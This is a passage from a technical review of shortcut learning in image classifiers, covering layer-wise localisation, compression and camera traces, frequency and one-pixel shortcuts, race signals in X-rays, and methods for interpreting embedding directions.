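All of these repairs to the head rely on the embedding still containing good evidence about the class. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) tested how much training on skewed data damages that evidence, and in which layers.

They divided each network into six blocks, with the head as the last. They then trained pairs of networks in parallel, one on clean images, where the cue does not predict the class, and one on skewed versions of the same images. The paired networks shared some blocks, so a network could have three blocks trained on clean images and three trained on skewed ones. They tested all the networks on the same clean images. The total damage is the error of the fully skewed network minus the error of the fully clean one.

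They split this damage in two ways. To measure what they call spurious feature encoding, they trained the first k blocks on clean images and the rest on skewed ones, and recorded how much of the extra error disappeared. To measure core feature forgetting, they trained the first k blocks on skewed images and the rest on clean ones, and recorded how much of the extra error remained. Their "encoding" is an effect on errors, which is not what a probe measures. The table shows how much each additional block contributed for a ResNet-18 on Waterbirds, with the skew applied to 127 of every 128 images.

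| Block | Spurious feature encoding | Core feature forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 11.7% | 1.1% |
| 3 | 18.9% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 27.2% | 2.5% |
| 5 | 35.4% | 28.6% |
| 6 (head) | 0.4% | 67.0% |

The last row matters most for methods that change only the head. With the other five blocks trained on skewed images, training the head on clean ones removed 67% of the extra error. The fully skewed network had an error rate of 18.2% and the clean one 2.1%, so a clean head would lower the error to about 7%. The remaining gap of 5 points from the clean network comes from evidence about the bird that the embedding lost or no longer encodes in a usable form. Across four architectures and three datasets, the head's share of the extra error was between 67% and 88%.

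This agrees fairly well with Kirichenko and colleagues, whose perfectly confounded network still classified 94% of the worst group correctly on plain grey backgrounds. Most, but not all, of the evidence survives. Fel and colleagues' frozen network avoided this problem because it never trained on the skewed images, so their success with a new head may not carry over to a network trained on them.

The 0.4% is more surprising, because it means that a head trained on skewed images made almost no extra errors when the five blocks below it had trained on clean ones. The head seems to rely on the background mainly because the earlier layers make the background prominent, which fits the results on whitening. But on CelebA, the head's share of this measure reached 17.5% with one architecture.

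No single block accounts for the damage. In a similar experiment on small photographs with a digit as a watermark, training any one block of a ResNet-18 on skewed images caused at most 5.1% of the extra error when the other blocks trained on clean images. The location of the shortcut's encoding also varies. In one vision transformer, blocks two and three contributed 80% of the encoding measure for the watermark, while on CelebA block five alone contributed 59%. A search in one fixed layer will therefore work better for some shortcuts than for others.

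A cue can also spread over the image as it passes through the layers. *Inference Dynamics* compares a Waterbirds image with a version that lacks the original background. At each layer, it replaces the activations at the background's positions with those from the other version, and measures

W = (original score − score after replacement) / (original score − score without the background)

W is 1 if the replacement removes the background's whole effect and 0 if it removes none. In both a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, W typically fell about 60% of the way through the network and stayed low after that. Corrections before this point gave a worst-group accuracy 7.4 and 8.6 points higher than the best later corrections.

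Later layers can still be corrected. Replacing the activations at every position would give a W of exactly 1 at any layer, since everything after it would match the image without the background. But in later layers, the background's influence has spread to the bird's positions. The embedding combines all positions, so methods that use it can still reach that influence, but separating it from the evidence about the bird is harder.

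### Controls for a claim of reliance

Almost any large enough change to an embedding will change a classifier's predictions, so the effect of removing the directions a method finds needs to be compared with the effect of removing random ones. ShortcutProbe's random subspace and Vitry and colleagues' randomly chosen concepts are controls of this kind. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) traces the idea to amnesic probing, which removes the same number of random directions as identified ones.

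A random control should match the length of the change to the embedding as well as the number of directions, because random directions may carry almost none of the embedding, as with ShortcutProbe's random subspace. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) applied this control to a model that handles images and text. None of 100 random directions of matched length had an effect comparable to that of the direction under study. However, the direction under study identified which of two tasks the model was doing with only 54.0% accuracy, while random directions averaged 82.5%, so choosing directions by how well they decode the task would have missed the effective one.

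To show that a network relies on a cue, researchers also need an unbiased model, which is the same network trained on data where the cue and the class are unrelated. If the cue is the background, the unbiased model will probably encode it too, but changing the background should barely affect its predictions. Researchers should repeat the whole search on this model, since the two networks may represent the background along different directions. If the search still finds a shortcut, as Vitry and colleagues' did on digits with random colours, its results on other networks are less trustworthy.

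The remaining risk is that the removed direction carried evidence about the class. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, points out that removal tests assume the procedure erases only the target information. In the earlier example of a head that uses only shape, the mixed direction (1, 1) correlates with the background, so a researcher might well call it "background". Removing it moves a waterbird on water from (1, 1) to (0, 0), and its score drops from 1 to 0. The test would wrongly indicate that the classifier relies on the background.

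Two checks would catch this mistake. The first repeats the removal on birds against a plain background, where removing a direction that carries only background should make little difference. The second fits a new head to what remains of the embedding and tests whether it still separates the classes as well as before. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) describes a further step, explicitly restoring the removed information to see whether performance returns. For a background shortcut, this would mean restoring only the background information and checking that the old mistakes return, which requires knowing what the direction represents.

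## Shortcuts that people cannot see or name

Seeing a cue and naming it are separate abilities, although knowing what a direction represents usually involves both. JPEG compression shrinks an image file by discarding fine detail. At high quality settings the loss is hard to see, yet "quality 85" is an exact name that lets anyone save another image the same way. By contrast, a hair-colour classifier trained on CelebA might respond to a blend of hairline, lips and make-up. Anyone can see these features, but no single name covers the blend.

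The table sorts several cues this way. "Ordinary" means nobody put the cue into the data on purpose, and "planted" means researchers did.

| Cue | Can people see it? | Can people name it? | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water behind a waterbird | Yes | Yes | Ordinary, and planted in Waterbirds |
| Blend of hairline, lips and make-up | Yes | Not with a single name | Ordinary (a hypothetical case) |
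| JPEG quality, resizing, camera make | Hardly | Yes | Ordinary, and planted in stronger form |
| Aperture, exposure time | Sometimes, as blur | Yes | Ordinary |
| A set of image frequencies | Often, as a texture | Loosely | Ordinary |
| One altered pixel per image | Barely | Yes, by position and colour | Planted |
| A faint pattern across the image | No | Only by whoever made it | Planted |
| Traces of a patient's race in an X-ray | No | The attribute has a name, but the traces don't | Ordinary |

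When testing whether a classifier relies on a shortcut, being able to name the shortcut precisely is more useful than being able to see it. Someone who suspects that a classifier uses JPEG quality can save one photograph at two quality settings and compare the predictions, much as Fel and colleagues compared the same bird on two backgrounds. A blend of features that people can see but can't specify is much harder to change.

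### Camera and compression traces

In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) looked in 47 pretrained networks for traces of how an image was processed, such as by compression, sharpening or resizing, and of the camera and settings used to take it. They call all of these properties metadata.

To measure how well each network encoded the metadata, they froze the network and trained a linear probe to predict the metadata from its embeddings. With six compression settings, guessing would be right 17% of the time. Probes on networks trained with images and captions, such as CLIP, could exceed 80%. A probe for cameras might instead recognise subjects that people photograph with particular equipment, so they hid the central 95% of each picture in the camera tests. On some networks, the probe still identified the manufacturer more than 30% of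 the time, compared with 11% for guessing.

They measured interference with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an image by finding the training images with the most similar embeddings. In one arrangement, training images of the correct class have the same compression setting as the test image, and all other classes have a different one. The second arrangement reverses this. If A₁ and A₂ are the accuracies in the two arrangements, the later work described below defines interference as

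|A₁ − A₂|

An embedding that is unaffected by compression gives the same accuracy in both arrangements. If compression moves embeddings further than a change of class does, most of the nearest neighbours in the second arrangement will belong to the wrong classes.

To study the effect of camera type, researchers photographed 730 objects or scenes with both a smartphone and an older digital camera. Given one photograph, a network had to find the matching one from the other camera. A network that did this almost perfectly could fall below 85% accuracy when all the wrong options came from the same type of camera as the given photograph.

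Interference is stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy because it shows that changing only the compression can change the answer. But interference is measured using similarity between whole embeddings, and a trained head could still put no weight on the compression. The two arrangements are also extreme, and accuracy was usually only slightly below normal when the training images had randomly assigned settings.

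### Correlations in ordinary training data

In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) propose that networks become sensitive to metadata because it correlates with the classes or captions used to train them. The researchers first measured these correlations in existing datasets.

Cramér's V between class and JPEG setting was 0.047 in the usual 1,000-class version of ImageNet and 0.067 in ImageNet-21k, which has about 21,000 classes. Both values are tiny compared with the 0.87 on Waterbirds. Part of each could be chance, which the paper doesn't discuss. Unrelated labels give an uncorrected V of roughly the square root of the ratio of classes to images, which is about 0.028 for the smaller dataset and 0.039 for the larger. Subtracting the square of this chance value from the square of the measured V, then taking the square root, leaves about 0.038 and 0.054, so ImageNet-21k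 still has the stronger correlation.

Networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k encoded more metadata and had higher interference than networks of the same design pretrained on the smaller version of ImageNet. This fits the explanation, but the datasets also differ in size and in how finely they divide the classes. Telling apart thousands of similar classes may require finer detail, which compression affects.

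Stojnić and colleagues also examined about 40 million images with camera information, drawn from LAION, a collection of captioned web images. They sorted the captions into 6,238 topics and found that football pictures tended to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. Exposure times differed between pictures of birds and kitchens, and apertures differed between pictures of weddings and eyewear. "Invisible" is a poor word for some of these properties, because a wide aperture blurs the background and a long exposure blurs movement.

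They then selected three sets of 6.4 million images. Compared with a random sample, the correlation between topic and camera settings was weaker in the first set (V = 0.166), the same in the second (0.255) and stronger in the third (0.396). They trained networks on each set with CLIP's method. The strongest correlation consistently produced the most interference, and the weakest tended to produce the least. The probe results were less conclusive, so interference rose without a clear rise in encoding.

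### Planting a correlation with compression

In a more controlled experiment, Stojnić and colleagues combined 11 JPEG quality levels between 75 and 95 with two ways of storing colour, giving 22 settings. They randomly assigned one setting to each ImageNet class, then recompressed every training image, using its class's setting with probability p and a random setting otherwise. Compression is unrelated to the class at p = 0%, while at p = 100% every image has its class's setting and Cramér's V is about 1.

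Even then, compression is only a partial shortcut, because a classifier would still need the picture to choose among the classes that share a compression setting. With 1,000 classes and 22 settings, about 45 classes share each one, so a classifier that used only the setting would be right about 2% of the time.

As p increased, ResNet-50s encoded JPEG settings more strongly and showed more interference. Their accuracy on ordinary test images hardly changed at first, then fell as the correlation became strong. But their accuracy rose with p when the test images had the same planted correlation as the training images. This is good evidence that the networks relied on the compression settings, because the two test sets contain the same photographs and differ only in compression. When embeddings of two classes from the p = 100% network were mapped, the images separated by compression setting and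 the classes mixed almost completely.

Correlating whole classes with a setting had a larger effect than correlating some of the images in every class. Planting a correlation with image size instead of compression gave similar results.

Whether natural correlations explain the sensitivity of ordinary networks is less certain. Networks trained at p = 0 encoded compression less than those trained on the original ImageNet, and Stojnić and colleagues take this as confirmation that the original contains such correlations. But random recompression also means the network is trained on every class at all 22 settings, so it learns to ignore the settings. This extra variety alone could explain the difference.

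Their experiment with artificial images raises the same doubt. They trained networks on pictures from Stable Diffusion, an image generator, all saved at one high-quality setting, so compression could not predict the class. A probe still identified JPEG settings with 29.9% accuracy, and interference was 2.0 points, comparable to training on real photographs. They suggest that the generator reproduces traces from its own training images. Another possibility is that networks encode compression unless training discourages it. Training on real photographs that share the same compression history would help separate these explanations, but web photographs have usually already been processed in unknown ways.

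### Sensitivity spreads between traces

Planting a correlation with JPEG compression also made networks encode resizing, camera make and aperture more strongly, although these had no planted correlations. Stojnić and colleagues conclude that the networks learn to use low-level traces in general. Every ResNet-50 they examined encoded compression strongly after the second of its five blocks. In later blocks, the network trained on original images lost some of this information, while the one trained with a strong planted correlation encoded compression even more strongly and also retained more information about resizing.

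Reducing sensitivity to one trace also reduced sensitivity to others. The first of two remedies tested adds random colour changes, blur and greyscale conversion during training. The second leaves a trained network unchanged and adds a linear layer after its embedding. A probe is trained to predict the JPEG setting from the layer's output, then the layer is trained to make the probe's predictions uninformative while staying close to the original embedding. These two steps alternate ten times. This method requires compression labels, which are easy to get by recompressing the images.

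The table shows the results for a ResNet-50 trained on the original ImageNet. Interference is in percentage points, and the last column gives the accuracy of a nearest-neighbour classifier.

| Remedy | JPEG setting predicted (chance 16.7%) | Camera make predicted (chance 11.1%) | JPEG interference | Camera interference | Class accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.3% | 23.8% | 2.7 | 3.5 | 78.2% |
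| Extra changes in training | 30.7% | 21.4% | 1.4 | 1.6 | 77.3% |
| Added layer | 31.2% | 19.4% | 0.8 | 2.3 | 77.2% |
| Both | 24.7% | 18.9% | 0.3 | 1.6 | 76.5% |

The added layer removed about 70% of the JPEG interference, although a probe could still predict the compression setting well above chance. The problem is small for this network. In the first row, even the extreme arrangements of compression settings change its accuracy by only 2.7 points. Applying both remedies reduces that change to 0.3 points but lowers ordinary accuracy by 1.7 points. The added layer seems more worthwhile for networks such as CLIP, which are more sensitive to metadata and whose accuracy it maintained or slightly improved.

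Stojnić and colleagues point out that this spread contradicts Li and colleagues' finding that reducing one shortcut often strengthens another. The results may differ because the two studies used different cues. Compression, resizing and a camera's internal processing all alter fine detail, so a network that responds less to fine detail becomes less sensitive to all three, whereas an urban background and a fireplug share no such property.

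Extra changes in training also raised accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of hand-drawn pictures, from 26.4% to 30.0%. Training on greyscale pictures probably helps a network recognise sketches, so this gain doesn't show that metadata had been causing the errors.

Whether these traces are shortcuts also depends on the task. Low-level traces are legitimate evidence for telling generated images from real ones, and networks trained with strong planted correlations were better at this task.

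### Frequency shortcuts

A Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of striped wave patterns, each with a frequency that gives the spacing and orientation of its stripes. In *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025) looked for small sets of frequencies that are enough for a classifier to recognise a class.

The search divides the grid of frequencies into large squares and repeatedly selects 60% of them at random. For each selection, it removes all other frequencies from a sample of training images and measures the classifier's loss on each class. The selections with the lowest loss for a class go to the next round, which uses smaller squares. After six rounds, 0.6⁶, or about 5%, of the frequencies remain. The search requires class labels, but no group labels and no prior idea of what the shortcut looks like. It took about 220 hours on one graphics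 processor for ImageNet, compared with an estimated 8,500 hours for an earlier method that removed one frequency at a time.

A class counts as having a frequency shortcut if the classifier recognises enough of its filtered images. With the threshold at 90%, a ResNet-18 had only one such class, "window screen". The network recognised 94% of that class's filtered images but only 66% of the unfiltered ones. Wang and colleagues see this as a sign that the classifier relies mainly on the frequencies kept by the filter and hasn't learned other features of the class.

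Another explanation is that the filter itself produces something like a window screen. A picture made from a few wave patterns often looks like a grid, and the search selects the frequencies that most favour the class. The 94% figure doesn't account for false positives. Applying the same filter to photographs of dogs would test for them. If the classifier labelled those photographs "window screen" too, the 94% would mean little.

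Classes with frequency shortcuts did better than other classes on newly collected photographs and on images with added noise, blur or weather effects, but worse on ImageNet-R, which contains cartoons, paintings and toys. The two groups did about equally well on sketches. Wang and colleagues' explanation is that most of the frequency sets correspond to textures, which survive the added effects fairly well but are missing or different in drawings. The same texture is therefore a shortcut for drawings but not for noisy photographs. However, these comparisons are between different classes, and classes with distinctive textures may simply be easier to recognise in photographs.

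Frequency shortcuts are hard to spot in the original image, but filtering can make them visible. A list of frequencies is not a reliable name for such a shortcut. When Wang and colleagues repeated the search on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they found different frequencies for "airplane" that all produced similar stripes at varying angles. The word "stripes" describes what the results had in common, though only vaguely.

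### Shortcuts planted in the pixels

Earlier researchers planted invisible cues in people's photographs to stop companies from training networks on them without permission. The changes were too slight for people to notice, but a network trained on the altered images would fail on normal ones. In *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* (2022, first released in 2021), Yu, Zhang and colleagues investigated why these alterations work.

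The alterations from several such methods were much easier to learn from than the original images. A linear model given only the alterations could fit the class labels with 91.5% to 100% accuracy, compared with 49.9% for the original images.

To test whether linear separability was enough to create a shortcut, the researchers made their own alterations without using a network. They chose a different random centre for each class and drew points around it, so that a linear model could separate the classes. They turned each number in a point into a uniform patch of 8 by 8 pixels, then made the resulting pattern faint enough to be barely noticeable. Each training image received a different pattern from its own class.

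A ResNet-18 trained on these images got only 13.5% of unaltered CIFAR-10 test images right, compared with 94.7% after ordinary training and 10% for guessing. On 100 ImageNet classes, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 11.0%. The patches were necessary because patterns that varied from pixel to pixel did not survive the random cropping and flipping used in training.

The effect depends heavily on how consistently the cue appears. When Yu and colleagues left a random 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images unaltered, accuracy on normal images was 85.7%, slightly better than the 82.6% from training on those unaltered images alone. The extreme results therefore come from perfect confounding, and the correlations in ordinary ImageNet are far weaker.

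A shortcut can be as small as one pixel. In *One-Pixel Shortcut*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) changed one pixel in every training image, using the same position and colour for all images of a class. For each class, they searched 8,192 combinations of position and colour for one that differed strongly and consistently from the original images. Training on the changed images lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images from 94.0% to 15.6%.

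They then moved the altered pixels between images, so that an image of one class could have another class's pixel. The network gave the label that matched the pixel 72.4% of the time. A network trained on unaltered images did so only 9.8% of the time, about as often as chance. This shows directly that the first network relied on the pixel. The experiment is possible because position and colour describe the cue completely.

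Different kinds of training weakened different cues. The table gives accuracy on unaltered test images after training on each kind of altered data. The whole-image noise comes from an earlier method that chooses alterations that minimise training loss.

| Training method | Whole-image noise | One pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.6% | 15.6% |
| Hiding a random square (Cutout) | 25.8% | 61.7% |
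| Random image changes and Cutout | 36.3% | 79.7% |
| Adversarial training | 83.0% | 11.1% |

Adversarial training adds small changes to training images, chosen to increase the network's errors. It counteracts faint noise across the image but has little effect on a single strongly altered pixel, which hiding a square of the image can cover. A remedy for one invisible cue may therefore fail on another, although this is not the case for camera and compression traces, which are related.

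These faint patterns are among the clearest examples of the pixel-level cues that Zheng and colleagues say ShortcutProbe can cover. Someone who has only the images can't see or name the patterns, even though their makers know exactly how to produce them.

### Patients' race in X-rays

Medical images contain cues that nobody added deliberately. The review *AI pitfalls and what not to do* reports that some COVID-19 classifiers learned which institution an image came from, like the pneumonia classifier that recognised hospitals. An auditor can check which hospital took each scan, but traces of race are harder to investigate.

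In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images, a task that radiologists generally consider impossible. The networks had ranking scores of 0.91 to 0.99, where 0.5 is chance, on chest X-rays from datasets they had not trained on.

Gichoya and colleagues tested several explanations for how networks predict race from medical scans. Body-mass index alone gave a score of 0.55, disease labels gave at most 0.61, and models that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached 0.65. When the researchers limited the brightness of dense areas such as bone, the scores for Black patients stayed at about 0.95. Networks trained on scans from a single hospital location or type of equipment also predicted race well.

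They also tried to find where in the image the information was. Removing any one part of a three-by-three grid made little difference, and in most cases networks did almost as well with a single part as with the whole image. Networks could still predict race after heavy filtering had removed either fine detail or broad structure. In some images with only the fine detail left, the radiologists among the researchers couldn't tell that they were looking at an X-ray. The researchers never isolated a feature that explained the result.

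In one control, a model trained on data with equal disease distributions scored 0.75, which is well above chance but much lower than the other X-ray results. This drop deserves more attention, but the main text doesn't discuss it. Balancing the data may have left fewer images to learn from, or disease may have contributed more to the score than the separate test of disease labels suggested.

The word "race" names the attribute that the networks predict, but not the traces in an X-ray that make the prediction possible. Researchers can use race labels to compare a diagnostic classifier's accuracy between groups. However, they can't directly test whether the classifier relies on those traces, because they would need to change the traces while leaving the rest of the X-ray alone, and the label doesn't tell them what to change.

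The experiments therefore show that X-rays contain information about race, but not that diagnostic classifiers use it. Gichoya and colleagues nevertheless write that AI models appear to produce different health outcomes by using their ability to recognize race. They base this on earlier findings of unequal accuracy and say that their study established no new disparities. Unequal accuracy can have other causes, such as the uneven classes in CheXpert.

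Later work on other medical data has given mixed results. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks could predict age and sex from ultrasound videos of the heart, including videos from other institutions. They predicted race less accurately, and those predictions didn't carry over well between institutions. Its experiments suggest that the networks inferred race from characteristics known to differ between patient groups. The X-ray result still stands, since it held up across institutions, but it doesn't extend to every kind of scan. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in vital signs?*, found that models can learn race or ethnicity from patients' vital signs alone.

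## Describing a direction after it has been found

A direction in a ResNet-50 embedding is a list of 2,048 numbers, and nobody can tell by reading them what the direction responds to. Researchers describe it by showing the images that activate it most, generating labels for those images, mapping the image regions that activate it, or editing an image so that its embedding moves along the direction, but each method can produce a convincing description that is wrong.

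### The images that activate it most

Zheng and colleagues used image galleries to interpret what ShortcutProbe had learned. They projected the embeddings of the training images onto the subspace, compared each projection with one column of the matrix A, and displayed the five most similar images. On Waterbirds, the images for one column had land backgrounds and those for the other had water backgrounds. On CelebA, the images for one column showed men and those for the other showed women. They concluded that the columns align well with the known biases in the two datasets.

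These galleries are weaker evidence than they look, because the attribute is correlated with the class in the training images. Suppose a column responded only to landbirds and ignored the background. About 95% of the landbirds in the training set are on land, so five picked at random would all have land backgrounds 77% of the time. The probability that five random waterbirds would all have water backgrounds is also 77%. Two directions that detected only the type of bird would therefore produce both Waterbirds galleries about 60% of the time.

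The same calculation can be applied to CelebA, where women make up 94% of the blond people in the training set. A gallery of five images for a blond-hair direction would therefore be all women 74% of the time. Men make up only 48% of the people with other hair colours, so a gallery for a darker-hair direction would be all men less than 3% of the time. A gallery of five men is therefore much better evidence of a gender direction than a gallery of five women. On Waterbirds, ranking the validation images instead of the training images would largely solve the problem, because their backgrounds are balanced within each class.

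A second problem is that ShortcutProbe's training determines the plane that the two columns span but not the columns themselves. Replacing (1, 0) and (0, 1) with (1, 1) and (1, −1) can change which images rank highest. A clean split into land and water may therefore depend partly on where training happened to stop. Repeating the search from different starting points would show how stable the galleries are.

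Zheng and colleagues show no gallery for CheXpert, where they used six columns. A CheXpert gallery would have been the hardest test, because a row of five X-rays may share something that even a radiologist can't see, such as the traces that let networks predict race.

Top images also come from only one extreme of a direction's range, and a small gallery can fail to show that the direction responds to a mixture of features. Vitry and colleagues found a concept for autumn foliage in about half of their runs on Waterbirds. The first four patches in their gallery fit that description, but the fifth was a bird's wing with a leaf-like camouflage pattern. Removing this concept could therefore remove some evidence about the bird. Another concept appeared in about a fifth of the runs and seemed to show coastlines, but many of its patches showed the edge between a bird and the sea.

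### Automatic labels

People tend to see what they expect in a gallery of patches, so Vitry and colleagues labeled the patches with NOVIC, an image classifier that can answer with almost any noun. For each flagged concept, they ran NOVIC on the 100 patches that most activated the concept, gave more weight to the highest-ranked patches, and kept the ten labels most associated with the concept.

Automatic labelling with NOVIC worked well on coloured digits, where the colour that went with a digit in training appeared among the top five labels of that digit's flagged concepts. On Waterbirds, the labels included "bamboo" and "lesser bullrush" for the common landbird concept, and "wave" and "sea" for the common waterbird concept. But the waterbird labels also included "gray whale", "blue whale" and "harbor seal", although the patches presumably show no whales. NOVIC seems to have labelled open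 water as an animal, much as a classifier with a background shortcut would. Automatic labels can therefore reflect the labelling program's own shortcuts.

The difficulty with CelebA is different. A common concept behind the answer "blond" was labelled "human hair", "hair", "body hair" and similar terms. These labels may all be correct, but they are too general to tell whether the concept is a shortcut, because the classifier should use hair colour, while hair length is a cue for gender. Many of the patches showed long blond hair, and Vitry and colleagues suggest that the concept captures shape and length rather than colour. They also point out that the two can't be separated using these patches, because colour and shape occur together in them.

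A matching concept for "not blond" showed only dark hair. Vitry and colleagues say their removal experiment indicates that this concept encodes a bias, although exactly what it encodes remains ambiguous. But it is uncertain whether the concept encodes a bias at all, because they removed all the flagged concepts at once and the rise in worst-group accuracy can't be attributed to any one of them. Removing random concepts also gave very variable results.

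Other CelebA concepts had labels for lips, eyebrows and eye make-up, or for the forehead and hairline. Another had labels such as "black", "sky" and "maroon", and responded to the colour of the background. Someone looking for a gender shortcut would probably have overlooked this concept because of its labels, but its correlation with gender was 0.318, about twice the average for flagged concepts.

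An earlier paper, *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space* (2022), finds a direction of failure for each class and then captions it, so nobody has to propose a shortcut before the search. But a direction that separates failures from successes can also reflect ordinary difficulty, such as small or blurred objects, and a caption for it could be just as fluent as one for a shortcut.

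### Maps of image regions

A map can show where in an image a direction gets its value, even if the direction has no name. This is particularly simple in a ResNet-50. Just before the head, the network has a list of 2,048 numbers for each of 49 locations, arranged in a seven-by-seven grid, and the embedding is their average. For a direction v and activations aᵢ at location i,

v·embedding = (1/49) Σ v·aᵢ

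Each location therefore makes an exact contribution to the total. If v responds to water, the contributions should be large around the bird and small on the bird itself.

The map is coarse, since each cell corresponds to a square of 32 by 32 pixels. It can also highlight the wrong place. *Inference Dynamics* found that the background's influence has spread to the bird's position by this stage, so the map for a background direction may highlight the bird itself. A direction that responds to hair colour would also produce much the same map as one that responds to hair length.

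*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) uses maps differently. Its method, OSCAR, compares three networks. The first is the classifier under audit. The second, a reference model, learns the same task from data in which a sensitive attribute such as gender is balanced between the classes. The third learns to predict the attribute itself.

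For each test image, OSCAR computes a heatmap of the regions that support each network's prediction. It divides the heatmap into small regions, ranks them by importance and takes each region's median rank over all the test images. The audited classifier and the attribute predictor may have similar rankings simply because both look at the middle of a face. OSCAR therefore uses the reference model's ranks to predict those of the other two networks and keeps only the prediction errors. The correlation between the two sets of errors is

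ρ = (1/(n − 1)) Σ z_audited,r · z_attribute,r

where n is the number of regions and each z is a region's error in standard units. Each product in the sum is one region's contribution, and these products make up the shortcut map.

Achara and colleagues tested OSCAR on hair colour and gender in CelebA, fluid around the lungs and sex in CheXpert, and Alzheimer's disease and sex in brain scans. The audited CelebA classifier was trained on 10,000 faces, including only 25 blond men and 25 non-blond women. With ResNet-50s, ρ was 0.96 on CelebA, about 0.91 on CheXpert and 0.89 on the brain scans. As they added more images that broke the pattern, ρ fell below zero on CelebA and towards zero on CheXpert.

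Linear probes would have missed this change. A probe's ranking score for gender was 0.982 on the most skewed CelebA classifier and 0.972 on the balanced one, so both encoded gender about equally well.

On the skewed CelebA classifier, the shortcut map highlighted the lower part of the face. With more balanced data, the highlighted area moved towards the hair. The CheXpert maps were diffuse. Achara and colleagues suggest that shadows from breast tissue may be part of the reason, but they warn that this human explanation may not match what the networks use.

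To test whether the maps mattered, they weakened activations in shortcut regions and strengthened those in task-related regions. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA rose from 20.8% to 74.8% with a ResNet-50. With shuffled maps it averaged 21.1%, though the standard deviation was 19.8 points. On CheXpert, the same procedure raised worst-group accuracy only from 25.9% to 30.3%, and with another architecture it fell slightly. The CelebA result is good evidence that location matters there, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the shortcut map, because the procedure also strengthened activations in the regions the classifier should use.

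As it stands, OSCAR can't describe an unnamed direction, because someone has to supply attribute labels to train the third network. It locates a shortcut that an auditor already suspects. It also assumes that the same region shows roughly the same thing in every image, which is plausible for cropped faces and chest X-rays but not for birds in the wild.

### Maps for groups of images

A single map for a whole dataset can hide shortcuts whose location varies between images. In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) therefore compute the correlations separately for every image, producing two maps for each. The shortcut map shows where the audited classifier agrees with the attribute predictor after accounting for the reference model, and the task map shows where it agrees with the reference model after accounting for the attribute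 predictor. They then use non-negative matrix factorisation to sort images with similar pairs of maps into eight overlapping groups.

They tested this on CelebA, CheXpert, Waterbirds and two more medical datasets, Camelyon17 and ISIC2019. Camelyon17 contains patches of lymph-node tissue, with the medical centre as the attribute, and ISIC2019 contains photographs of skin lesions, with the source collection as the attribute.

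The groups help find mistakes. After learning the groups on half of the test images, the researchers ranked each image in the other half by the error rates of the groups it resembled. The top 20% contained far more than 20% of the errors. In one CelebA group, nine of the ten most typical images were misclassified, and nine of the ten showed men. However, the researchers displayed the two groups, out of eight, with the highest error rates, so ten images from one of them are weak evidence about the groups in general.

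Finding errors doesn't establish that the maps show the shortcut. Covering parts of the image tests this more directly. For a vision transformer, the table gives the accuracy gap, in percentage points, between the best and worst of the four groups defined by class and attribute. Each mask covers an eighth of the image, and the random masks avoid the main shortcut regions.

| Dataset | No mask | Shortcut regions masked | Task regions masked | Random regions masked |
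|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 23.7 | 28.1 | 74.4 | 32.5 |
| CheXpert | 36.9 | 29.6 | 58.3 | 60.1 |
| Waterbirds | 41.6 | 42.5 | 81.9 | 53.9 |
| Camelyon17 | 31.6 | 39.5 | 43.4 | 35.9 |
| ISIC2019 | 38.2 | 34.5 | 34.2 | 36.7 |

If the shortcut maps were right and the masks covered enough of the shortcut, the third column should be clearly lower than the second. That happened on CheXpert. On ISIC2019 the gap shrank by 3.7 points, but masking the task regions reduced it just as much. On Waterbirds, where we know the shortcut is the background, masking the shortcut regions made almost no difference. Masking an eighth of the image is probably too little, because plenty of water remains visible. The task maps do better, since masking those regions did far more damage than random masking on CelebA and Waterbirds.

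Changing the network's activations worked better than masking pixels. Weakening shortcut regions and strengthening task regions narrowed the gap by 12.8 points on CheXpert and 9.7 on Waterbirds. Camelyon17 improved by only 3.1 points. Achara and colleagues note that a medical centre can affect its images through staining, scanner properties and colour, which change the whole image and are hard to suppress in one place.

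A bright cell on these maps is also easy to misread, because it can mark a region that both networks rank lower than expected. The contribution is a product of two errors, so a region that both networks rank 1.5 standard deviations lower than expected contributes 2.25, the same as one that both rank 1.5 higher. Achara and colleagues acknowledge this and warn against interpreting the maps as causal evidence.

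### Edited images

Editing an image can separate features that share a location, such as the length and colour of hair. To test whether the "hair" concept on CelebA responds to length, one could lengthen the hair in a photograph without changing its colour and see whether the concept's activation rises. If the class score also changes, the classifier relies on something the edit changed.

*Discover the Unknown Biased Attribute of an Image Classifier* (2021) used a generator, a network that turns a list of numbers z into an image. It represents an attribute as a hyperplane, the set of points where

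w·z + o = 0

One value of the attribute lies on each side of the hyperplane. Adding increasing multiples of w to z produces a series of images in which the attribute gradually changes, so a person can see what the direction means. Earlier work learned such hyperplanes from images with attribute labels. This method doesn't need those labels and instead adjusts w and o to find the attribute that biases the classifier. However, because the direction belongs to the generator, the search can't find a cue that the generator can't produce.

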